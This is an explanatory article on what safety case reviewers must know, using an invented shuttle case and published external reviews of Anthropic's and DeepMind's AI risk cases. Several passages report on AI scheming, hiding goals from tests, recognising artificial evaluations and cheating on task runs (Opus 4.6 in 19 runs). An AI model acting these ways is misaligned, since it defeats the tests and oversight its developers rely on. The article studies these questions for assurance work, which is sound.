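# Competence, training and certification of safety case reviewers

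## What does a safety case reviewer do, and what is competence?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railway signalling, military aircraft, infusion pumps and self-driving vehicles, and some AI companies now publish similar documents about their models. In some industries the law requires a safety case before work can start. An offshore petroleum facility in Australian waters needs one in force at every stage of its life. In Great Britain a company may not convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, has formally accepted its safety case. Both rules appear in *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British network of safety engineers.

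Someone has to read the case and judge whether it holds. That person is the reviewer, whatever their title or employer.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is an assertion that the writer must show to be true with appropriate confidence. ONR's example is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release, both in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to its support, including any assumptions. Evidence consists of the underlying facts, such as calculations, test results, operating experience and data on how people perform. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a full case tends to look like a tree, with a summary report at the top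 and test records at the bottom. ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular notation for the tree.

Many engineers use the wider term "assurance case", which covers properties such as security as well as safety. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, also requires the writer to justify the choice of top-level claim. This matters to a reviewer because a case can prove its top-level claim even when that claim is the wrong one to prove.

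A small invented case shows the parts together. A driverless shuttle runs on a private campus at 20 km/h, and its developer offers this case for it:

| Part | The shuttle's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle will have fewer than one serious-injury collision per 100,000 operating hours. |
| Argument | A camera-based detector sees pedestrians at 8 metres and the shuttle brakes in time. If the detector misses someone, an emergency brake takes over. |
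| Evidence | Stopping tests on dry tarmac; a detector test with 50 misses in 50,000 images, recorded in summer; trials of the emergency brake, which fails once in 1,000; 20,000 operating hours without an injury. |

### Who reviews, and what each reviewer decides

Several people might review the shuttle case, and they would not all be answering the same question.

The independent safety assessor (ISA) has the most exact job description. It comes from the ISA Working Group, which is affiliated to the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and other British professional bodies. According to the group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), an ISA, who must be independent of the people who design, build or run the system, judges whether its safety requirements suit the planned use and whether it meets them. The first part is easy to overlook. An ISA on the shuttle would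 have to ask whether one serious injury per 100,000 hours is a suitable target for a campus, as well as whether the shuttle achieves it.

The ISA plans the assessment, audits the project's procedures, reads its documents and runs extra analyses where they seem necessary. The ISA may also attend tests that bear on a severe hazard. At the end, the ISA states clearly that the system meets its safety requirements or will do so, often by endorsing the safety case. British railway projects must appoint an ISA for safety-critical work. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, also requires independent assessment, which it calls "functional safety assessment", and requires more independence the more safety depends on the system.

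An ISA should not help to write the case, because people who give advice gain a stake in its success. ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) allows general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but warns against telling a project team which design option to take or how to mitigate a particular hazard. If the team rejects the ISA's judgement, the ISA should, under the code, make sure that whoever is responsible for the system's safety understands the consequences. ISAs can warn and escalate, but the code gives them no power to halt a project.

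A regulator's inspector does have the law to draw on. ONR's inspectors decide whether a case is adequate, and ONR uses their opinion in deciding whether a plant may be built, started up or kept running. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), which announced the present guide in June 2026, assigns both the writing and the ownership of the case to the "dutyholder", the organisation responsible for the site. ONR wants dutyholders to treat the case as a working document for running the plant safely, and is concerned that many have been writing cases mainly to satisfy the regulator.

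The certification body's assessor checks only whether the product meets the requirements of a named standard. For the shuttle, that might be UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lists topics a safety case must address. The ISA code excludes this kind of compliance check from independent safety assessment, but the result may still count as evidence. A certificate for the shuttle could therefore be another item in the bottom row of the table, for a different reviewer to assess.

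A developer's internal reviewer decides whether the safety case is ready for anyone else to see. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which defines a widely used way of drawing arguments as diagrams, recommends giving this job to colleagues who have kept some distance from the case or, failing that, to people who can imagine being responsible for accepting it. Such reviewers can be tough because, according to the standard, those who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

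AI companies have begun to pair internal review with external review. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a pilot report on the risk that its models deployed as of summer 2025 might act harmfully of their own accord. It published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside reviewer does in practice. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of the internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR then rated the report's main claims on how clearly Anthropic had presented the evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. It accepted the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but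 not negligible". It was uncertain about a lower-level claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR's verdict was an opinion, given after the public had already been using the model for weeks. METR admitted that it would have been less confident without that uneventful record. Not every report gets an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Outside reviewers sometimes write the assessment themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents its own pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

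### What competence means

All these reviewers need competence, but Sandom complained in *Competence Considerations for Systems Safety* (2015) that people often use the word without understanding it. This matters because safety assurance ultimately depends on the people who do it, so any doubt about their competence also casts doubt on the claims they have approved.

Regulators broadly agree on what competence means. HSE's *Why is competence important?* describes it as the ability to carry out responsibilities and activities "to a recognised standard on a regular basis", through a mix of skills, experience and knowledge. *Rail staff competence*, from the British rail regulator ORR, adds that competence may include a willingness to follow agreed standards and rules, which is a matter of conduct. Combining the two, competence is the ability to do a stated task to a stated standard, drawing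 on knowledge, skill, experience and conduct.

Conduct may matter most in that list for a reviewer, because a reviewer who is too proud to admit that a section made no sense will let it through. HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), written with the IET and the British Computer Society, states that competent people should know their own limits and be willing to point them out.

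Competence also depends on the "stated task". HSE gives the example of a programmer who is competent to write engine management software for cars but may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. Until they learn this, HSE would not call them fully competent to write suspension software, even though it is in the same industry.

Competence is hard to see, so employers look at things that usually accompany it, most obviously training. But two people can take the same course and leave with very different abilities. A qualification is slightly better evidence because somebody has assessed the holder, though HSE still tells employers not to let certificates replace their own assessment. It suggests asking whether the examination came straight after the course, in which case it may show only short-term recall, and whether it tested experience and behaviour in real situations or just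 theory. An employer should also ask how closely the examination setting matched the job.

Length of experience is an unreliable sign of competence. According to HSE, newcomers to a task do not know what they cannot do. Training and practice first show them their limits, then help them overcome those limits until good work becomes habit. Some people later become unaware of their limits again, because the technology changes or they develop bad habits through routine. A reviewer who has approved safety cases for twenty years may still be competent or may have slipped back in this way, which is why HSE wants employers to keep monitoring people they have already judged competent.

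Authority is the easiest of these to mistake for competence, because a job title seems to show that its holder can do the job. An appointment gives someone the right or duty to decide but doesn't improve their ability. For example, an inspector with full power to reject the shuttle case might know nothing about cameras, while an outside expert who understands the detector perfectly might have no say in whether the shuttle runs. British law adds to the confusion by requiring employers to appoint a "competent person" to help them meet their health and safety duties. HSE's *What is competence?* explains that this role takes more than the ability to do a particular task safely. Under HSE's 2007 guidance, employers should assign people only to work for which an assessor has found them competent, and empower them to refuse any other work.

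Competence can be shared across a team. According to the ISA code, one assessor is unlikely to be able to cover a complex system alone. The team should have enough competence between them, one person should take overall responsibility, and the ISA should justify the team's competence in writing.

### Why reviewing differs from writing

Reviewing a safety case overlaps with writing one, but someone who writes them well may not be able to review them well. The author knows the system and chooses what to include, while the reviewer works from the document and, as SCSC points out in its standard, usually knows the system less well. Part of the reviewer's work is checking what the document contains, for example whether every claim has something supporting it, and software can do some of this. It is harder to notice what is missing, such as a hazard nobody listed, a test nobody ran, or an omitted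 fact that would undermine the argument. SCSC considers this one of the most difficult parts of the process because the search has no natural end, and it says that a reviewer needs extensive domain knowledge to do it.

Psychologists have some evidence that people are bad at noticing what an analysis leaves out. *Fault Trees* (1978) reports an experiment with diagrams that break down a car's failure to start into its possible causes. The diagrams had between four and eight branches, such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, plus one for "all other problems". College students were quite insensitive to what the experimenters had left out, and so were experienced garage mechanics, who presumably knew the missing causes well. Judging these diagrams is very different from reviewing a safety case, so the result is only a warning, but it suggests that knowing about a cause and noticing its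 absence are separate abilities.

Reviewers do sometimes catch omissions. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR noticed that Anthropic's list of the conditions its argument depended on left out the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. If that stopped being true, the argument about sabotage inside other companies would become much weaker. A few weeks later, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that a different Anthropic argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. In both cases the reviewers had to think of a possibility that the text they were reviewing did not mention.

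The best-known failure of review in this field concerns RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with the deaths of 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, published in 2009, strongly criticised the aircraft's safety case. He found that poor safety cases like the Nimrod's shared several faults, including arguments written to show that a platform was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe, and audits that checked process rather than substance. He also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York, who had warned that challenging a safety case's assumptions takes different skills from developing the case, and that the skills needed to challenge it are too often missing. Kelly's warning was expert opinion, not a measured finding. ONR reprinted it for its inspectors in 2026.

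Accounts of what the challenger needs usually describe three kinds of expertise. Domain knowledge covers the technology of the kind of system under review, its setting and the ways such systems have failed before. Skill in argument is the ability to follow how each claim depends on its support and find the step that might fail. Statistical literacy is the ability to judge what data do and do not show about a claim. A reviewer of the shuttle case would need to know about cameras, brakes and pedestrians, follow how the detector and the emergency brake together support the claim, and judge how much support 50,000 images, 1,000 trials and 20,000 hours provide.

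## How much must a reviewer know about the system?

A reviewer who knew nothing about vehicles could still follow the safety argument for the shuttle, and might approve it. According to the argument, the detector picks up a pedestrian 8 metres away and the shuttle can stop within 8 metres, so it stops in time. The reasoning is valid, and tests support the stopping distance. But the developer ran those tests on dry tarmac, and campus roads sometimes freeze, which would make the stopping distance longer.

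### What ice does to the shuttle case

A vehicle that brakes steadily travels a distance of v²/2a before it stops, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, the speed it loses each second. The shuttle travels at 20 km/h, or about 5.56 metres per second, so v² is about 30.9. On dry tarmac it can decelerate at about 6 m/s², so it stops in 30.9/12, or about 2.6 metres. On ice the tyres grip poorly and deceleration falls to about 1.5 m/s², so the stopping distance is 30.9/3, or about 10.3 metres. If the detector first detects someone 8 metres away on ice, the shuttle will still be moving at about 9 km/h when it reaches them.

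Even this is generous, because it assumes that the brakes act the moment the pedestrian comes into range. Every half-second of delay adds 2.8 metres. More powerful brakes would not help, because the tyres' grip limits braking on ice. If the shuttle drove more slowly, at about 15 km/h, it could stop within 8 metres on ice even with half a second of delay.

A careful reader with no engineering background might notice that the tests covered only dry tarmac and ask about other surfaces. The same reader might also ask about the tarmac's colour or the campus's height above sea level, without knowing which question matters. Someone who knows vehicles can pick out ice as the one difference that quadruples the stopping distance. They would also know what to ask next, such as who grits the road and whether the shuttle can detect ice.

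Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through a similar problem for a car that must recognise stop signs. They note that how far away the car must see a sign depends on its maximum speed and its worst braking performance in adverse road conditions. They require the detector to find the sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres. A reviewer who sees only the finished requirement may concentrate on the 95% because it looks more demanding, but the 80 metres is just as dependent on assumptions that could be wrong, in this case about tyres and roads.

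### How far competence transfers

An assessor who had spent a career on railways might well have caught the problem with ice, since railway engineers worry about trains sliding on wet leaves. The same assessor might be slower to think of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, because fences keep most people off railway lines.

In its 2007 guidance, HSE treats the transfer of competence between jobs as a matter of degree. Someone who can wire equipment from a diagram can do it almost anywhere, and an assessor can easily test and certify that skill. HSE's example at the other extreme is a programmer who understands engine software but not how a suspension can fail. HSE also gives a sample assessment of an imaginary engineer, John Smith, for a role designing software for emergency shutdown systems in the chemical industry. Smith has designed control software for a car plant. He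 can turn requirements into a design and explain how to test it, but the assessor records that he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems. If a shortfall is minor, HSE would let someone take on a very similar role with precautions such as closer supervision.

The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) is more optimistic about experienced people. It treats the ability to apply knowledge in new applications and domains as a stage in an assessor's development, and it expects an expert to be able to work in novel situations. But it also expects an expert to understand why engineers do things the way they do and to know how systems have failed in the past. The group advises anyone hiring an ISA to check competence more rigorously when the design is new or untried, or when a failure would have worse consequences.

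The two positions are compatible if skill in method transfers between fields better than knowledge of failures. An assessor who moves from railways to shuttles still knows how to search for hazards, how to trace a claim to its evidence and when to distrust a tidy answer, but has to learn how cameras fail and what pedestrians do. This is professional judgement, not a measured result, but it suggests asking a reviewer from another field how systems like this one have failed before, which is more specific than asking about years of experience.

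### Insiders and outsiders

The people who know a system best are usually those who built it. An insider at the shuttle company would know whether the shuttle had ever slid on frost and which parts of the documentation were out of date. But insiders also pick up the company's habits of thought. If everyone there has tested only in summer, the lack of winter tests may seem normal to them. The garage mechanics in the *Fault Trees* experiment also overlooked what was missing, even though they knew the subject.

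In METR's first review for Anthropic, an outsider's question led the developer to correct its own mistake. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. The text is weaker evidence if training has put pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic at first answered that any such pressure on its models had been negligible. Only Anthropic could examine its training process, but it did not look closely enough until METR asked for more detail. It then found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

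Outsiders also make mistakes, raising some objections because they don't know things that insiders take for granted. In the March 2026 review, METR dropped or softened several objections after hearing Anthropic's private explanations. For example, METR had thought that Claude Opus 4.6's greater willingness to help with AI safety research needed further analysis, but withdrew the point once it learned the cause.

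An outsider can also lose their independence of mind by reading the developer's analysis first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how a system might cause harm before comparing their list with the developer's. It also suggests that each member of the review team make an individual assessment before the group discusses it. For the shuttle, the reviewers would write down everything that could stop the vehicle braking in time, probably including ice, before they opened the safety case.

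### What a team can hold, and what its leader must understand

No single person needs to know everything about the shuttle. A brake engineer could work out the 10.3 metres and a computer vision specialist could confirm the 8 metres. Under the ISA Working Group's framework, individual assessors do not always need to be able to carry out a technique themselves, though understanding it helps. The group's example is the HAZOP, a structured study in which engineers look for hazards by asking what would happen if each part of a process strayed from its intended behaviour.

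Dividing the work among specialists creates a new way to miss hazards. The brake engineer may accept a stopping distance of 10.3 metres and the vision specialist a detection distance of 8 metres, and the danger appears only when someone compares the two. Snow makes the problem worse because it lengthens the stopping distance and may also shorten the distance at which the camera can detect a pedestrian. Two specialists could each correctly report a modest loss of performance in bad weather while the shuttle as a whole was unsafe.

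The lead assessor is responsible for comparing the numbers. The lead does not have to know how to train a detector or design a brake, but must understand each specialist's result well enough to ask what it depends on. Asking two simple questions, "Eight metres in what light?" and "Stops in what distance on what surface?", would reveal that both answers depend on the weather.

Advice differs on the lead's background. The ISA Working Group says that a lead ISA usually needs more competence than the rest of the team, plus either a set number of years as an ISA in the domain or a qualification such as Chartered Engineer. Barrett and colleagues, writing about AI, would choose the most experienced member of the team, who would probably have used the safety case method before and might also know the technical side of deploying AI. They prioritise experience with the method and rely on the leader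 to recruit people with the other knowledge needed. The leader then reads everyone's first impressions and assigns each part of the analysis to someone with the right background. This could work well if the leader can recognise gaps in the team's knowledge, but a leader who knows only the method may not realise, for example, that nobody on the team understands cameras.

### What machine learning adds

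Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of rules written by an engineer, so reviewers can't rely on written rules as they would with ordinary software. Nobody at the shuttle company wrote a definition of a pedestrian for a reviewer to check. The nearest thing to a specification is the collection of images the detector learned from, and a reviewer has to know how to assess it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, sets out a six-stage method for building this part of a safety case. The developers establish what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe, and turn that into requirements a model can meet. They then justify the data, the training and the results on inputs the model has not seen. In the last stage, they check that the component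 still meets the safety requirements once it is part of the working system.

The second stage shows why a reviewer needs some technical knowledge. In the stop sign example, Paterson and colleagues begin with three requirements in ordinary terms. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then replace all three with a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure for detectors. This score combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, so a detector could in principle offset weakness in one area with strength in another. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and they ask for calculations to show that a detector that reaches 0.90 also meets the original requirements.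 A reviewer who did not know what the score measured would have no reason to look for those calculations.

The detector must also maintain its score as conditions vary. The example lists these conditions as rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and signs that are damaged or partly hidden, with ranges that domain experts help to set. It omits snow, which may be fine for a car in Lisbon, but a reviewer of a car for Oslo should object.

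Paterson and colleagues ask for data that is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reviewer has reason to ask whether the shuttle's 50,000 summer images meet each requirement.

Relevance is how well the data represent the place where the system will work and the equipment it will use. The data would be less relevant, for example, if the images came from a different camera, mounted higher than the shuttle's. Accuracy includes whether people labelled the images correctly. If a labeller overlooked a child half hidden by a hedge, and the detector missed the child too, the test would count the miss as a success.

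Balance concerns how many examples the data contain of each kind of thing that matters. The detector missed 50 pedestrians in 50,000 images, a rate of 0.1%. Suppose only 100 of the images showed people in wheelchairs, and all 50 misses were among them. The detector would then be missing half of the wheelchair users in the images, and the overall score would not show this. Completeness concerns whether the data cover the full range of conditions. The summer images do not, because they contain no snow, no dark winter afternoons and few people in hooded coats.

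Engineers use "distribution shift" for a change, like the one from summer to winter, after which the inputs in use no longer resemble those in training or testing. A detector may cope or fail badly, and the summer score cannot show which. SCSC guidance on autonomous systems includes the objective that "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." For the shuttle, that would mean testing in winter, or having a reliable way to notice unfamiliar conditions and slow down or stop. The developer can also cause a shift by changing the detector. If the company retrains it in October, the July test was run on a version no longer in use.

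A reviewer should also ask whether the test images were independent of the training images. If the company filmed ten walks across the campus and divided the frames at random between training and testing, almost every test scene would also appear in the training images. A good score would then show little about how well the detector recognises people who were not in those images.

Any test of an AI system raises two further questions. The first is whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The shuttle's safety case depends on the detector spotting people at 8 metres, from a moving vehicle, in time to brake. If most of the pedestrians in the images were 3 metres from the camera, the test measured something easier. The second question is whether the result carries over to real use, where the lens is dirty and the shuttle is shaking. Taking a million more summer images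 would reduce sampling error but would not answer either question.

The guidance on machine learning does not cover the rest of safety engineering. Paterson and colleagues explicitly assume that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V2* (2020), from an SCSC working group, addresses a wide readership, including machine learning practitioners, safety engineers and regulators, but it deliberately concentrates on autonomy and the technology behind it. A reviewer who had learned only from these documents might never think about the tyres, despite asking good questions about the images. To prevent such gaps, Paterson and colleagues want safety engineers and machine learning developers to describe the system's surroundings together.

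Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components such as image classifiers, not for large language models. Reviewers of frontier AI have had to adapt older methods or create their own.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind claimed in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most capable humans to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities. The conclusion follows if a model needs both abilities and Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one, so, as with the shuttle's case, most of the interesting questions are about whether the premises are true.

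Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case as outsiders. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Their combined expertise covered safety assurance, AI governance, technical machine learning and AI model testing. All had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, but some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

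The team started by reading about safety cases and the review method. Each member then read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts. Their pooled notes already contained many of the problems that the team later developed in detail. How readily someone spotted concerns "was clearly correlated" with their experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance. This is a believable impression, but only an impression, because the team had six people and published no figures. The team still pooled the newcomers' notes with the rest, and it did not return to a few of the pooled points in the six weeks of structured analysis that followed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.

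The main findings fall into groups according to the knowledge that a reviewer would need to reach them:

| Knowledge needed | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Safety engineering | DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or set a target for acceptable risk. It did not specify whether the "model" included its tools and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It published no structured record of hazards. |
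| AI | The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. DeepMind had not proved that the model was trying its best in the tests. |
| Both | Tests of behaviour alone could not support a decision with such high stakes. The comparison between AI systems and human employees under supervision was weak. DeepMind gave no measurable sign by which to tell when the case had expired. |

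The first group contains questions that a railway or nuclear assessor would ask about almost anything, such as what the system is, who will use it and how much harm is too much. The reviewers had to supply their own threshold for severe harm, which they put at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also borrowed a scheme from the car industry that rates a hazard by how bad the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone could control it. The first rating followed from DeepMind's own concern with severe harm. Exposure could be high if staff throughout Google used the model, and control was uncertain. The team concluded that the case needed very rigorous evidence. The method carried over from another field, but the team still had to understand AI to fill in the ratings.

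The findings about AI depended on knowing what the tests could detect. The team asked whether the test tasks fairly represented the ability being tested, whether the model had really done badly on them, and whether that result would hold in deployment. It judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. They only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use, which is the claim the safety case needs. The result for situational awareness was similar.

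A reviewer needed to know both safety engineering and AI development to judge when the case would expire. A safety engineer knows to ask how long a case remains valid, and DeepMind had informally limited this one to the model's immediate successors within four months. Someone who knows AI development would add that planning and awareness of context make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking.

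One of the reviewers' strongest objections drew on domain knowledge of how similar systems had failed, and required no expertise in machine learning or safety methods. DeepMind's argument assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required exceptional stealth. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Since both were accidents, they show that ordinary controls can fail but are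 less direct evidence about deliberate harm.

The seriousness of the other findings depends partly on the safety case's purpose. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision, but admitted that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Some of the missing documents may exist inside the company. The team spent part of its four person-months reconstructing what it had not received, including an analysis of how the model might cause harm. It noted that, with closer contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

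### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much better access in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. The three reviews compare as follows:

| | METR, October 2025 | METR, March 2026 | Barrett and colleagues, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | A small team | A small team | Six people, part-time |
| Duration | About ten weeks | About three weeks | Three months |
| Unpublished material | Full report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | None, apart from a clarification of the main claim |
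| Developer's role before publication | Anthropic checked the review and changed nothing | Anthropic could veto the review; METR reworded one minor point | DeepMind could comment on a draft |

Access let METR partly test the developer's answers. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time of publication METR had interviewed only one, and found no substantial inconsistency. The exchange also led Anthropic to revise the report under review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

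Most of METR's objections drew on its expertise in testing AI models. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, partly because users could trick it into ignoring its rules. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, because how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with how capable it is. A reviewer without experience of such models could easily have accepted Anthropic's reasoning.

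The main objection in March 2026 was that test results might not carry over to real use. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to look for harmful tendencies in Claude Opus 4.6. METR expected that the model could recognise such scenarios as artificial. If so, good behaviour in them would reveal little about behaviour elsewhere unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognised them and how this affected its behaviour. In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it warned that the two counts were not strictly comparable.

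METR also questioned a staff survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior researcher. Five of the 16 participants initially answered that the model could already replace one or was likely to within three months, and Anthropic then contacted those five. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that four changed their answers and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR added that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result would have left a wide range of risk open. METR had also run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which led it to doubt that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work. Here, knowing how insiders who use a model misjudge it was more useful to the reviewer than knowing more about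 the model itself.

The reviewers' backgrounds seem to have shaped what they looked for. METR accepted that the overall risk was low if each route to catastrophe on Anthropic's list carried little risk, and concentrated on the evidence about each route. Barrett and colleagues drew up their own routes to harm and asked for a model of the system and a target for risk, as engineers in older industries would. Some of this difference must come from the documents, since Anthropic had written a much fuller report and answered questions about it. Neither review could fully replace the other. A team with both METR's access and testing experience and a safety engineer's habits would have been better equipped than either group.

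Access has widened since then. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 included access to their most capable internal models, and one METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of its AI agents. This gives an outsider some of an insider's knowledge, though a reviewer who stayed for years might start to share the company's assumptions.

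Better access does not make up for missing expertise. In the report on automated research, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, since a model that could not yet automate AI research was unlikely to be able to automate dangerous work elsewhere. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR told readers that it had not investigated the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in relevant areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

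## What skill in argument does reviewing require?

The shuttle also has an emergency brake, which takes over if the detector misses a pedestrian. The detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the brake fails once in 1,000 trials, so the developer multiplies the two rates and concludes that both will fail together one time in a million. A vision specialist could confirm the first rate and a brake engineer the second, but the conclusion is still wrong because both systems use the same camera.

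The chance that two systems both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails when the first already has. The developer used the brake's ordinary failure rate for the second number, which is correct only if the brake is no more likely to fail when the detector misses. Suppose low sun or mud on the camera causes one in ten of the detector's misses. The emergency brake can't see in those cases either, so both systems fail at least 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 of the time, a hundred times more often than the developer claims.

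Both test results can still be accurate. On these numbers, something blinds the camera in only about one encounter in 10,000, so 1,000 brake trials would probably include no such case.

### Taking the argument apart

To find this flaw without relying on luck, a reviewer can start by restating the claim exactly. "One in a million" needs a unit, because the detector's rate is per image and the brake's is per trial, while injuries depend on encounters with people. A fuller claim would be that when a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path, the chance that neither system reacts is one in a million. The developer would then have to explain how a rate per image becomes a rate per pedestrian.

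Even with that explanation, the argument needs a premise that the developer never wrote down. A reviewer can find it by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if every stated premise were true. Here it could be, if the two failures tend to happen together, so the missing premise is that they are independent. In an aviation example from Rushby (2015), *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, an engineer argues that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them. The argument holds only if the part has no other mode of operation, and a reviewer has to notice that somebody must show this.

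The reviewer then checks the evidence. According to SCSC's handbook, the writer should justify any difference between the conditions in which the evidence was gathered and the conditions the claim covers. The shuttle's engineers presumably ran the brake trials with a clean lens in decent light. If so, they measured how often the brake fails when its camera works, which is useful but does not answer the question.

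The reviewer also searches for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt some part of the case. Philosophers distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. A wiring diagram showing that one camera feeds both systems undercuts the shuttle's argument. The camera might never go blind and the true rate might still be one in a million, but the developer has lost the reason for believing it. A log showing that a blinded camera caused one miss in ten rebuts the claim, because the rate must then be at least one in 10,000.

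The difference affects what the developer has to do next. New evidence might repair an undercut argument, whereas a rebutted claim forces the developer to change the claim or the shuttle. The difference also affects how the reviewer should word the objection. SCSC's standard for argument diagrams warns that reviewers easily attack sound evidence when they should be attacking how it has been used. If the reviewer writes that the brake trials are unconvincing, the developer may run another thousand trials, get the same result and consider the objection answered.

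Defeaters can have defeaters of their own, and the standard includes symbols for drawing them. For example, the developer might reply that the emergency brake also has radar, and the reviewer would ask whether the radar can stop the shuttle without confirmation from the camera.

The last task is to build the strongest case that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did when they drafted counter-cases to DeepMind's argument. The case against the shuttle might begin with low winter sun blinding the camera as someone steps off the kerb. If a pedestrian enters the shuttle's path once every five hours, both systems will fail to react to someone once in 5 million hours by the developer's figure, but at least once in 50,000 hours by the corrected figure. If each of these failures causes a serious injury, the shuttle's injury rate is at least twice what its top-level claim allows. A reviewer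 who noted only that the two failures may not be independent would not know whether the flaw was serious enough to reject the case.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

Similar mistakes appear in published safety cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight public industrial safety arguments and chose three that a reader without expert knowledge of the field could follow. Two of the researchers separately read each argument, marked any reasoning that seemed faulty and noted why. They then compared notes and agreed on which marked passages were fallacies.

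| Safety case | What they read | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Different fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
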